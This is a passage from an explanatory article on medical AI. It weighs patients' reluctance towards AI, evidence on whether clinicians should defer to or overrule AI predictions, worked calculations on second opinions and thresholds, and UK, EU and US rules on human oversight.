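This reluctance has limits. In one experiment, participants chose repeatedly among providers that differed in type (human or robotic), accuracy (81%, 84% or 87%) and price ($20, $40 or $60). The estimated effect on their choices was −29.8 for a robotic provider, 26.5 for accuracy and −2.2 for price, so the type of provider mattered most, with accuracy close behind. Accuracy would probably have mattered more if it had varied by more than six points. The standard deviation for provider type was 52, much larger than the average effect, so a sizeable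 minority probably preferred the robotic provider.

Pezzo and Beckstead pointed out that participants preferred the AI when it outperformed the human. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020) agreed in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision*, but replied that they had claimed only that people count AI as a disadvantage, which better performance can outweigh.

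Later studies give uniqueness neglect mixed support:

- *Diverse patients’ attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis* describes a US experiment in which 47% chose an AI clinic over a human doctor. Telling people that the clinic's staff would listen carefully to their lifestyle, values and goals multiplied the odds of choosing it by 1.27. That would raise a share of 44% to about 50%. Telling them that the AI was more accurate than specialists had a larger effect (1.48), enough to raise 44% to about 54%.
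- *Drivers and social implications of Artificial Intelligence adoption in healthcare* used two representative European samples during the COVID-19 pandemic and found no support for uniqueness neglect by AI. Instead, a feeling that human doctors neglected people's uniqueness played a part in whether they would choose an AI physician.
- When AI only supports a doctor, some experiments find that patients trust the doctor as much as before, while others find that they see the doctor as less competent, empathetic or trustworthy, according to *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*.

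The US result is weaker support than it looks, because the personalised clinic offered a 45-minute interview as well as an AI system. People may have liked the idea of someone listening to them for that long.

All of these experiments measure what patients believe, so they can't show that tools overlook unusual patients or that doctors do better. A doctor can also be wrong about who is an exception, and one who makes too many exceptions may be less accurate than the tool. The argument is therefore strongest when the doctor can name a specific fact that the tool did not take into account. A general feeling that every patient is different isn't enough, since that is equally true of the patients for whom the tool is right.

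### A clinician sees and hears things that are not in the data

Even a tool that could handle any unusual patient would have only the information someone had entered, and a doctor in the room can notice more. Dennison, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *The public are receptive to risk-based innovations*, asked 21 people in the UK to think aloud about new ways of estimating cancer risk, including AI that analyses medical records. Some thought that a GP could notice outside factors that an algorithm would miss. They also worried that records might be out of date, especially for people who rarely see a doctor, and suggested checking the records before running the AI. Participants who had concerns about AI wanted it used as a side-by-side or secondary check.

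One tool for diagnosing attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) in adults uses screening questionnaires and data from clinical interviews. Hildt points out that it has no information about posture, facial expression or other things a psychiatrist would normally notice in conversation. The practitioners in western China similarly objected that a computer couldn't consider a patient's psychology.

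But what a clinician learns from meeting a patient can mislead. A confident patient may seem healthier than a nervous one with the same disease, and a tool that has no data on their manner can't make that mistake. Some participants in the study by Dennison and colleagues expected AI to be more accurate than a GP for this sort of reason. In the accompanying survey of 999 people, supporters of AI often mentioned its ability to analyse large amounts of data without human error, bias or lack of time. Developers can also add information to a tool. Epic's sepsis model, for example, already uses nurses' assessments.

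A doctor can combine the score with what they have seen, as long as they examine the patient properly before accepting it. The argument is therefore much stronger in a GP's surgery or on a ward than in a screening service, where a radiologist reading a mammogram usually hasn't met the woman and works from much the same image as the software. But the UK survey found a great deal of worry about over-reliance on AI for cancer scans, and that worry needs a different justification.

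### Thresholds contain value judgements

No accuracy test can settle how many false alarms are worth one early diagnosis, so whoever sets an alert threshold makes a value judgement.

A little algebra shows what a threshold implies. Let *p* be the probability that a patient has the condition, *B* the benefit of acting if they do, and *C* the harm of acting if they don't. Acting is worthwhile when *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, so the break-even point is:

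*p* = *C* / (*B* + *C*)

The early sepsis tool's 5% alert threshold therefore implied that catching one case was worth 19 false alarms. At a threshold of 4% the figure would be 24, and at 10% it would be 9. These figures assume that the probabilities are accurate and that staff act on every alert, but any threshold implies some such ratio, even if nobody calculated it.

Patients may reasonably disagree about the acceptable ratio of false alarms to missed diagnoses. One woman might accept many unnecessary biopsies to avoid a late diagnosis, while another who has already been through several false alarms might not. The American Marketing Association's *Patients Trust AI More When the News Is Bad* describes five studies in which people were less willing to follow an AI recommendation when it gave them the all-clear than when it gave them bad news.

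In medicine, paternalism means deciding what is good for patients without asking them. Critics use the term AI paternalism when a tool's designers make that decision and the doctor passes it on as if it were a neutral fact. Designers can make such a decision when they set the tool's threshold or choose its goal. If they design it to rank cancer treatments by expected survival, for example, they assume that survival matters most, though some patients would give up a few months of life to avoid severe side effects.

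A tool that asks patients what they value can still depend on its designers' own value judgements. Hildt discusses an experimental program that advises on ethically difficult medical decisions. Its inputs include the patient's willingness to take risks and whether they put length of life before quality of life. It then scores a proposed treatment from 0 to 1, and its designers counted 0.5 or above as approval, a cut-off Hildt calls arbitrary. Hildt also notes that the program never defines central concepts such as "autonomy". It also leaves out fairness to other patients.

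A better objection is that doctors have thresholds too. A cautious radiologist recalls more women than a relaxed one, and neither asks the women what they would prefer. But a written threshold is visible, and a hospital can change it. This is a good reason to publish thresholds and let patients help set them, and it means the argument does not favour doctors' judgement as such. The doctor still has an important role after the threshold is set if the tool displays a probability, because the doctor can discuss with the patient what to do about it. When the tool displays only an alert, someone else has already weighed the harms and benefits. In mass screening, where one threshold has to serve everyone, a panel of patients could choose it.

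### A doctor who cannot explain a decision cannot discuss it

Patients need reasons to agree to a treatment or question it, and doctors can only pass on reasons they have. If a recommendation rests on a tool that gives none, the doctor can tell the patient little more than that a computer produced it. Hildt says that users of such a tool can only choose whether to rely on it. On this view, clinicians can treat AI advice as a second opinion only if it comes with an explanation.

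The people Dennison and colleagues interviewed did not want a risk category that nobody could explain. They said it would make them lose trust in the NHS, particularly if the category was "high risk".

In *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021) concluded from five experiments with 2,699 participants that people overestimate how well they understand doctors' decisions. If so, people who demand explanations from AI are partly holding it to a standard that doctors don't meet either. An experienced doctor may recognise a disease at a glance and work out the reasons afterwards. Doctors also prescribe some drugs, such as lithium, without a full account of how they work.

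Software that explains another program's output isn't an easy solution. Hildt describes a study in which researchers trained three image-reading models to classify the severity of dementia from brain scans, each with an accuracy above 82%. They used a program called LIME to highlight the areas of the brain that had influenced each model. The highlighted areas overlapped only partly, although the models were doing the same task. LIME approximates a model's behaviour and may not represent its inner workings, so a doctor who repeated its explanation to a patient might be giving the wrong reason for the result.

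Patients probably don't need their doctor to explain how the software works, but they do need the doctor to have thought about the case. Suppose a tool gives a high cancer risk partly because of recent weight loss, and the patient says that they have been dieting. A doctor with their own reasons for suspecting cancer can reconsider them, while one who has only the score doesn't know whether the dieting changes anything. The doctor can also tell the patient how often the tool is wrong and for whom, as the dementia group asked clinicians to do, without knowing how it works.

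### A clinician who copies the tool no longer checks it

A second opinion is useful when it catches mistakes that the first one made. Suppose a tool misses 5% of cancers and a doctor misses 10%, and their misses are unrelated. If the hospital recalls everyone whom either of them flags, it misses only the cancers that both miss, which is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5% of cancers. If the doctor copies the tool, the hospital still misses 5%.

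Recalling more people also means more false alarms. The table shows an invented example of 100,000 people, 1,000 of whom have cancer, in which the doctor and the tool each wrongly flag 5% of the healthy people.

| How the hospital decides | Cancers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 100 | 4,950 |
| Doctor copies the tool | 50 | 4,950 |
| Recall if either flags, unrelated errors | 5 | about 9,650 |
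| Recall if either flags, half of the tool's errors shared | 25 | about 7,430 |
| Recall only if both flag, unrelated errors | 145 | about 250 |

Compared with a doctor who copies the AI, one who judges independently finds 45 more cancers and causes about 4,700 more false alarms, or roughly 104 for each extra cancer. Deciding whether that is worth it is a value judgement, as setting a threshold is. Hospitals could reduce the false alarms by having another doctor review the cases on which the first doctor and the AI disagree, though that reviewer would also miss some cancers.

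A doctor who can overrule AI advice protects patients from missed cancers only if they also look at the scans the tool did not flag. If the doctor looks only at flagged scans and can only dismiss them, the hospital misses 145 cancers, more than the doctor would miss alone.

Even partial copying would lead to more missed cancers. A doctor who copies the tool on half the scans and reads the rest independently would miss about 28 cancers under the "either flags" rule, compared with 5 if they read every scan independently.

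The 0.5% figure is optimistic because cancers that are hard for software to detect are often hard for people too. If the doctor misses half of the cancers that the tool misses, together they miss 2.5%. If the doctor misses all of them, the figure is 5%, and the second reading finds nothing new. This seems to have happened in the Copenhagen trial of cardiac-arrest alerts. Hildt reports that the dispatchers and the software missed the same patients, although the software missed fewer. The software could therefore still have helped the dispatchers, who could have added little to it.

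In this example, copying the tool halves the doctor's misses from 100 to 50 without adding false alarms, so a hospital short of radiologists might sensibly accept it. But the hospital would then be relying on the tool alone, and should not count the doctor as a safeguard.

The second opinion could also come from another program. The ADHD tool combines a model trained on patient data with one that follows rules drawn from clinical guidance and an interview with a clinician. It gives a yes or no only when the two agree, and otherwise refers the patient to a senior psychiatrist. In tests at a clinic, its accuracy was about 94% to 95%. But two programs that work from the same questionnaires have the same gaps in their information, and neither can detect that a patient misunderstood a question. A doctor who talks to the patient is less likely to repeat a program's mistakes.

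### Whether the worry is only a preference for the familiar

Sceptics could reply that people are defending what they are used to. Doctors follow guidelines that give the same advice to everyone who meets the criteria, and a doctor in a hurry can overlook a patient's individual circumstances as easily as software can. Some evidence supports this view. In a 2024 poll for the Royal College of Radiologists' *The Future of AI in Healthcare* (2025), 76% of people who were very familiar with AI were comfortable with its use in healthcare, compared with 40% of all respondents.

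Familiarity can't fully explain the resistance to AI, though. In the uniqueness experiments, people stopped resisting AI when its care was personalised, and a personalised AI is no more familiar than any other. They also didn't mind AI when choosing for somebody else, which is hard to explain if they preferred clinicians only because they were familiar.

Greater knowledge doesn't always make people more comfortable either. In the surveys, UK graduates were less convinced of AI's benefits than other people. The Ada Lovelace Institute found the same of people who felt well informed about technology, though only for some non-medical uses such as facial recognition. In the radiologists' poll, people with a long-term illness were less comfortable with AI than healthy people (32% against 41%), though they presumably know healthcare better than most. But they are also likely to be older, and older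 people in the poll were less comfortable in general, so age may explain some of the gap.

The comparison with guidelines weakens the arguments about unusual patients and unrecorded details, because both depend on a doctor who pays attention. In the European study, people who felt overlooked by human doctors were more open to an AI one, which suggests that people notice when doctors don't pay attention. Guidelines contain hidden value judgements too, so anyone who objects to a tool's threshold should also ask who chose the guideline's cut-offs. One difference from AI tools is that guidelines usually come with published reasons, and a doctor who knows the reason for a rule can see when it doesn't apply.

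The case for an independent check doesn't depend on what people are used to, because a doctor who copies a colleague's reading without looking at the scan removes the check just as one who copies an AI's reading does.

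## The case for giving AI predictions more weight

A clinician's independent check of an AI prediction improves accuracy only if it corrects more mistakes than it introduces. Some researchers doubt that it usually does, and think ignoring good advice is the larger danger. Doctors already make many errors without AI. Sánchez cites one estimate that, in the United States each year, diagnostic errors affect about 12 million adult outpatients, and another that they kill or permanently disable about 795,000 people. A tool that could prevent some of these errors can't help if the doctor dismisses its advice.

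### Clinical versus statistical prediction

The argument is older than modern AI. In a 1954 book, the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of turning information about a person into a prediction. In clinical prediction, an expert weighs up the information and forms a judgement, while statistical prediction uses a formula based on past cases. Meehl was asking how best to combine the facts, so a person may still have to supply those that go into the formula, including impressions from an interview.

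About 20 studies had compared statistical formulas with expert judgement by then. The formula did at least as well as the expert in all of them, though many of the formulas could have been better. *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005) credits Meehl with making the comparison a central question in applied psychology and defending it against many objections. One came from the psychologist Gordon Allport, who argued that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80% chance of reoffending. But someone still has to make a decision about that delinquent. If they know nothing else relevant, predicting that everyone in the group will reoffend is right 80% of the time, and no other policy does better. Allport's objection matters in practice only if the expert can tell who the exceptions are.

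In a 2000 meta-analysis, William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 comparisons of statistical methods with clinicians' judgement in health and human behaviour. The statistical method was clearly more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and the clinician in 6% to 16%. In the rest, they were about equal. *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes a later preface to the 1954 book, in which Meehl put the clinicians' share at no more than 5%, slightly below that range. Clinicians did relatively worse when they had interview data, perhaps because they gave too much weight to their impressions. This counts against the argument that meeting a patient gives a doctor an advantage.

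The evidence from medical diagnosis is less one-sided. In the few direct comparisons, simple diagnostic rules have rarely beaten doctors' judgement. The two often differ mainly in their thresholds for diagnosis, so one misses fewer cases but raises more false alarms.

### Why a fixed rule can beat an expert

A formula gives the same evidence the same weight every time, which no expert can do. A doctor might perfectly know a rule that is right in 80% of yes-or-no cases but, through tiredness or distraction, give the opposite of the rule's answer in a random 10% of cases. The doctor would then be right in 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of cases, six percentage points fewer than the rule. The public seems to recognise this problem, since people in the King's College London survey trusted a tired doctor less.

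A formula can also get its weights from thousands of recorded outcomes, while a doctor often never learns what happened to a patient. But consistency helps only if the weights are good, because a bad formula makes the same mistake about every similar patient.

### Algorithm aversion

People may reject a formula even after seeing that it is more accurate than a person, a tendency that Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey called algorithm aversion in 2015. In their experiments, participants made predictions, such as how well business students would do, and could earn money for accuracy. Before choosing whether their payment would depend on a statistical model's predictions or a person's, some participants watched the model make predictions and saw how they turned out. These participants were less likely to choose the model, even if they had also seen it beat the person. They seemed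 to lose confidence in a model faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* that other studies found that non-experts preferred algorithmic decisions but experts did not. If that pattern holds in medicine, doctors may be more reluctant to use AI advice than their patients would be.

But ignoring an algorithm isn't always a sign of aversion, because some advice is wrong, including most of the sepsis alerts. A fair test of aversion needs advice that is more accurate than most of the people who receive it.

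### Radiologists who underweighted AI predictions

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test with 227 professional radiologists. The radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients and estimated the probability of various abnormalities. For some cases, they also saw the probabilities from an AI model trained on about 224,000 X-rays. The researchers separately varied whether the radiologists saw the patient's clinical history, which the model did not use. They measured accuracy by agreement with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

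The model alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to the model's, but did not make them more accurate on average. Clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%.

The average effect was flat because gains in some cases offset losses in others. AI predictions helped when they showed high confidence that an abnormality was absent, and when the radiologist would otherwise have been unsure. They did harm when they were uncertain, or when the radiologist was already confident that nothing was wrong.

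To explain this, the researchers compared the radiologists' estimates with the best possible use of both sources. Their method uses odds, which are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a 20% probability means odds of 0.25. If the AI offers new evidence, the doctor should multiply their own odds by a number that expresses how strong that evidence is. With logarithms, the multiplication becomes an addition, and each source can have its own weight:

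log(final odds) = *b* × log(strength of AI evidence) + *d* × log(doctor's own odds)

Someone who used both sources correctly would give each a weight of 1 (*b* = *d* = 1). The radiologists' estimated weights were 0.26 for the AI and 0.88 for their own opinion. For example, a radiologist might start with an estimate of 20% and see AI evidence that should multiply the odds by 10. The correct new estimate is 71%, but the radiologists' weights give only 35%.

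Radiologists also treated the model's prediction as entirely new evidence, even though it was based on the same X-ray they had examined. When the model gave a probability between 20% and 60%, they raised their estimates on average, although the best use of the evidence would have lowered them. Giving the AI more weight would not have fixed this mistake and could have made it worse.

The researchers conclude that, unless radiologists learn to combine the evidence properly, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist without AI. That conclusion is based on an average, and 48% of the radiologists improved with AI. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) uses the same three experimental designs to examine who gained. It reports an average accuracy of 90.1% without AI and 90.6% with it. Among radiologists who were equally good at judging their own reliability, the less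 accurate ones gained more.

### Doctors who scored below the language model

The trial by Goh and colleagues, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), is out of date as a test of the technology because GPT-4 is several generations old. But it led many researchers to ask why doctors gained so little from a strong model. The 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases, and graders marked their reasoning as well as their diagnoses. Those with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* adds that doctors with GPT-4 took 519 seconds per case and the others took 565, which was not a significant difference either.

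The result doesn't prove that the doctors rejected good advice, because they wrote their own questions and some may never have received answers as good as those the researchers obtained. *From Tool to Teammate* tested this explanation with a customised GPT-4 that guided clinicians through a shared diagnostic process. Clinicians who used it scored higher than those who used conventional resources.

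*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence that doctors leave AI advice unused, because it includes an analysis of what the AI told each doctor. In the 2026 version of the study, 101 US generalist physicians wrote treatment plans for cases adapted from real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. Each physician handled two cases with conventional resources, two with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and two with any resources they liked. Specialists had already rated thousands of possible actions for benefit and harm.

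Doctors did better with GPT-5.4 than with conventional resources, but still scored below many AI systems working alone. Those who used the chat averaged only 1.8 exchanges per case. In the transcripts, GPT-5.4 had often suggested an appropriate action that the doctor left out. Adding all of its recommendations to the doctors' own plans would have produced higher scores than either the doctors' actual plans or GPT-5.4 as they had used it, so the doctors also had something to contribute.

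The scoring may exaggerate the doctors' shortfall. It counted an action as missing unless the plan mentioned it, and many omissions involved counselling and follow-up. A doctor might arrange a follow-up appointment without writing it in the plan, although the instructions asked for complete plans.

### AI alone, clinicians alone and both together

Recent meta-analyses of diagnosis from medical images have mixed results. *Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography* compares clinicians alone, AI alone, and clinicians using AI. *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures* compares clinicians with and without AI, and *Image-based artificial intelligence for preoperative differentiation of pancreatic cancer from pancreatitis* compares AI alone against clinicians. The table gives sensitivity, then specificity.

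| Task | Clinicians alone | Clinicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding fractures on CT scans | 83%, 93% | 88%, 93% | 89%, 92% |
| Finding fractures, mixed imaging | 73%, 94% | 87%, 95% | Not compared |
| Telling pancreatic cancer from pancreatitis | 77%, 80% | Not compared | 88%, 88% |

On CT scans, clinicians with AI were about as accurate as AI alone, so there is no sign that their involvement reduced accuracy, but this comparison is based on only three studies. The gap was larger for pancreatic cancer, though the studies varied widely and did not formally test the difference on the same patients.

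AI has outperformed physicians by wider margins on some written cases. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared a system called Doctorina with eight physicians on primary care cases. Doctorina's top diagnosis matched the reference answer more often than any of the physicians' did, by 7 to 47 percentage points. Each comparison covered only about 30 cases, so the margin over any one physician is uncertain.

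Doctors who see AI advice correct many of their errors, but far from all. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered questions before and after seeing an AI's answer, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers, left 105 wrong and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), individual physicians corrected between 35% and 47% of their initial errors. The AI may also have been wrong in some of the uncorrected cases, so the share of errors left uncorrected is only an upper limit on how often doctors failed to follow correct advice.

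Many studies can't show whether a clinician's involvement lowered accuracy, because they don't report how the AI performed alone. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* identified 67 diagnostic studies that compared clinicians with and without AI, and only 36 of them also reported the AI's performance alone.

The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments from medicine and other fields. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The combination did 0.46 better than people alone when people were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone.

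In one set of experiments, people correctly judged whether hotel reviews were fake about 55% of the time, an AI model about 73%, and the two together 69%. For identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when the AI is wrong. The studies they reviewed date from 2020 to mid-2023, before today's language models, and many participants were not clinicians. If their explanation is right, though, people will find it harder to judge when to overrule AI as it improves.

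### When overruling the AI lowers accuracy

Supporters of greater reliance conclude that in some tasks a clinician's power to overrule AI lowers accuracy, so deferring to it can be the right policy. A short calculation shows when this happens. Let *q* be the share of yes-or-no cases in which the clinician overrules the AI, and *w* the share of those cases in which the AI was wrong. Each correct override gains one right answer and each mistaken override loses one, so accuracy changes by:

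*q* × *w* − *q* × (1 − *w*) = *q* × (2*w* − 1)

Overruling an AI improves accuracy only if the AI is wrong in more than half of the cases the clinician overrules. An AI that is right in 90% of cases makes 100 mistakes in 1,000. A clinician who overrules 50 of those 1,000 answers at random will correct about 5 mistakes and spoil about 45 right answers, so accuracy will fall to about 86%. For the clinician to improve on the AI, at least 26 of the 50 overruled answers would have to be wrong.

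This assumes that all mistakes are equally bad, which is rarely true in medicine. If missing a cancer is much worse than raising a false alarm, a doctor may be right to overrule an AI's all-clear even when the patient probably doesn't have cancer. Letting doctors add a recall is therefore easier to justify than letting them cancel one.

Some screening tools already work without a clinician checking each result. Sánchez describes a trial in 900 people with diabetes in which an AI system looked for diabetic eye disease and no specialist reviewed its readings at the clinic. The system had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, which met the targets agreed with the US regulator.

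### The broken leg

Meehl also described the best-known objection to following a formula. In his example, a formula gives a 90% probability that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday, but the professor has just broken a leg. Someone who knows about the injury should abandon the prediction, because the formula doesn't include that information and a broken leg makes the trip very unlikely.

Doctors sometimes have relevant information that a model lacks. For example, a high white blood cell count might raise a patient's risk score when the doctor knows that the patient has just started taking steroids, which can raise the count without an infection. Agarwal and colleagues also found that, among X-rays with similar AI predictions, radiologists' own estimates still helped to separate patients with an abnormality from those without one.

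The usual reply is that people think they have found a broken-leg exception more often than they really have. In Meehl's example, anyone can check the injury, and it makes a trip to the cinema very unlikely. In the calculation above, a real broken leg puts *w* close to 1, whereas a poor hunch about a patient may leave it near the AI's ordinary error rate.

Developers can add common facts about patients, such as recent steroid treatment, to a model's data. But a model may have too few examples of a rare fact to learn what it means for a patient. Even strong supporters of statistical prediction therefore have reason to let clinicians overrule a model when they know a rare fact of this kind.

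### How far the results apply to patients

A model's test results are a good guide only while new patients resemble those it was tested on. Wu and colleagues altered case details in ways that should not have changed the advice, and every AI system they tested did worse. Epic's first sepsis model also performed poorly when outside researchers tested it. Telling clinicians to defer to it would have made matters worse. Supporters can answer that doctors' skills may not transfer perfectly to new patients either, and that a hospital can test and adjust software more easily than human judgement. But this argument supports deferring to a tool only where someone has recently tested it on local patients.

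Researchers also choose which cases to include. Agarwal and colleagues left out children and poor-quality images. Wu and colleagues selected cases with enough detail to answer and added information where it was missing. These choices probably make cases easier for both doctors and AI, so they don't necessarily explain the AI's lead, but its performance on messier cases remains uncertain.

In a written case, a clinician has already questioned the patient, noticed the relevant signs and decided what to record. The AI's advantage is less clear when doctors have to hold the consultation themselves. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* found no significant difference between unaided physicians and AI alone. The physicians' odds of being right were 0.56 times the AI's (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 1.59). The study was too small to rule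 out either a large advantage for AI or a modest one for physicians.

This gap matters less when clinicians, like AI systems, work from images or records, as radiologists and specialists answering written questions often do. Wu and colleagues argue that critics should also consider the harm of leaving things as they are. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of their cases, compared with 2.9% to 24.6% for the AI systems. But doctors who reject AI advice rarely do nothing, so the fairer comparison is with the doctor's own plan. In the same study, doctors' plans scored below those that leading AI systems wrote alone.

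## The case for AI advice that a clinician can overrule

People can accept that AI often outperforms doctors and still not want it to make the final decision. Most of the public and most regulators prefer a compromise in which clinicians use AI advice but can overrule it, and someone is answerable if a patient is harmed. Even without showing that doctors are more accurate than software, supporters can argue that a doctor will occasionally have decisive information the tool lacks, that patients need a person who can answer their questions, and that a court can hold a doctor or a hospital to account but not a program.

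### What people asked for in public workshops

In March and April 2026, the polling company Ipsos ran workshops for the Health Foundation, a UK health charity, on how regulators should treat AI in healthcare. The 78 participants, in York, Milton Keynes and Cardiff, heard from experts, worked through real uses of AI and discussed what mattered most to them.

Ipsos' *New research finds accuracy and oversight are public's top priorities* reports that participants put accuracy first and generally expected a tool to be at least as good as the relevant clinician. They also wanted human oversight, particularly for diagnosis, and saw AI as support for clinicians rather than a replacement. They welcomed shorter waits, but only once accuracy and oversight were secure. They accepted lighter rules for administrative tasks.

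Thornton, Gardner and colleagues (2026) conclude in *The public's views on the regulation of AI in health care* that people largely support AI provided it is accurate and a human oversees it. These conditions can conflict, because a clinician who too often overrules an accurate tool lowers accuracy.

A group of 78 can't represent the whole country, but larger surveys also show that people want oversight. A 2026 UK government report describes a survey of 2,214 adults in which every use of AI became less acceptable without oversight, and higher-risk clinical uses lost the most support. In the report's online workshops with 26 young people, unpaid carers and people with a learning disability, participants cared more about who would be accountable for harm than about a technical explanation of how the AI worked.

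### When the doctor and the AI disagree

King's College London asked people what they would want if an NHS-approved AI system disagreed with their doctor's diagnosis. A majority (55%) wanted a second doctor to review the diagnosis before anyone made a decision, and 26% wanted their own doctor to decide. Another 9% wanted to hear about the disagreement and decide for themselves. Only 7% wanted to follow the AI, although that option included the statement that evidence showed the AI to be more accurate than doctors in such cases.

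Asking for a second doctor can be the most accurate choice, so the 7% doesn't necessarily mean that people care little about accuracy. Suppose each doctor is right in 80% of yes-or-no cases and the AI in 90%, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 1,000 cases, the first doctor and the AI agree on 740 and are both right in 720 of those. They disagree on the other 260, where the AI is right in 180 and the doctor in 80. A second doctor who judges those 260 cases independently will be right in about 208.

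| Who decides when they disagree | Right answers per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|
| The patient's own doctor | 800 |
| The AI | 900 |
| A second doctor | 928 |

In this example, letting the patient's own doctor decide is the worst option, because the AI is wrong in only 31% of the disagreements. The second doctor's advantage over the AI disappears once the AI is right in more than about 94% of all cases. It disappears at a lower AI accuracy if doctors tend to make the same mistakes, or if the second doctor sides with a colleague out of loyalty. A hospital would also need a second doctor for about a quarter of its cases, which many hospitals could not provide.

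Some people would let AI decide without any review. King's asked respondents when they would be comfortable with this, and 36% said a professional would always have to review the decision, 27% would accept it for minor or non-urgent conditions, and 23% would accept it once AI had proved more accurate than professionals. This 23% is higher than the earlier 7% partly because the second question allowed several answers. The second question also didn't mention a doctor who disagreed. People may be willing to skip a routine review but still want one when their doctor objects.

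### What the National Commission recommended

The UK has consulted the public most extensively on how to turn this compromise into policy. In September 2025 the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices, set up an independent commission of clinicians, regulators and technology specialists. The commission gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people over a year, according to the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026).

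The commission's call for evidence received 761 responses. Among respondents, 77% of patients and members of the public thought the existing rules were too loose or somewhat loose, while 65% of those from industry thought they were too restrictive or somewhat restrictive. People chose whether to respond, so these figures don't represent the country.

Clinicians raised the problem of over-reliance themselves. The UK government report lists concerns from the commission's discussions with 117 people from 31 professional and healthcare organisations. Participants thought staff would trust AI too much when short of time, especially if it seemed authoritative or had official endorsement. They also said that whether someone questions the AI depends on workplace culture, and that less experienced staff might not feel safe doing so. A formal right to overrule AI therefore does little for junior doctors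 who expect to get into trouble for using it.

The final report, from the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026), contains 44 recommendations. Several would affect how much a clinician has to catch alone:

- New AI models would start under close supervision, like learner drivers with L-plates, and gain fuller authorisation as they proved themselves in real use.
- Regulators would monitor tools throughout their working life and could fine manufacturers who broke the rules.
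- Contracts between manufacturers and healthcare providers would state who is responsible for which risk controls. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* explains that this should stop frontline staff from carrying the whole burden after a tool goes into use.
- Healthcare providers would train their staff to use AI, according to Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare*.

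Most of this concerns manufacturers and hospitals, not the moment a doctor reads AI advice. That is sensible for risk scores, whose errors show up only in the records of many patients. It is less helpful when a radiologist has stopped looking carefully at scans the software hasn't marked, because this can happen even when the software works exactly as its makers promised.

The government confirmed on 6 October 2026 that it would take forward all 44 recommendations, as Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026) reports. No law has changed yet. Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) says the MHRA has promised a detailed plan by spring 2027 and a working group to clarify the responsibilities of manufacturers, providers, professionals and regulators.

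### What the rules require now

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems, which include many medical devices, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help the overseer stay aware of the tendency to rely on the output automatically, which the Act calls automation bias. A separate article requires organisations that use such systems, including hospitals, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

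But someone can know about automation bias and still be affected by it. Article 14 also sets no minimum for how many of the system's mistakes an overseer must catch, so a hospital could comply by appointing a well-trained radiologist who almost never changes a result.

These duties were originally due to apply to AI in medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to August 2028. A month later it proposed that the Act's high-risk requirements should no longer apply directly to medical devices, which would leave more to medical device law.

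American law, by contrast, treats a clinician's ability to check advice as a reason to regulate a tool less. Under a 2016 law, some decision-support software doesn't count as a medical device if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations and so don't have to rely primarily on them. Software that analyses medical images can't qualify. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026. The previous version, from 2022, warned that automation bias gets worse in urgent situations, when clinicians have no time to consider other information. The revision is more permissive towards software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate.

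The exemption depends on whether clinicians could check the reasons a tool gives, whether or not they do. If they rarely read those reasons, neither the regulator nor the doctor scrutinises the tool.

The UK has no equivalent of Article 14 and relies largely on professional duties. The General Medical Council, which regulates UK doctors, tells them that they remain responsible for the decisions they make when using AI. *Accelerating AI in the NHS*, a guide by the law firm Capsticks, says that using AI does not reduce a healthcare provider's duty of care and that over-reliance can lead to negligence claims. But a patient would find it hard to show a breach of duty if staff had used the tool correctly and taken all reasonable measures.

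### What patients want to be told

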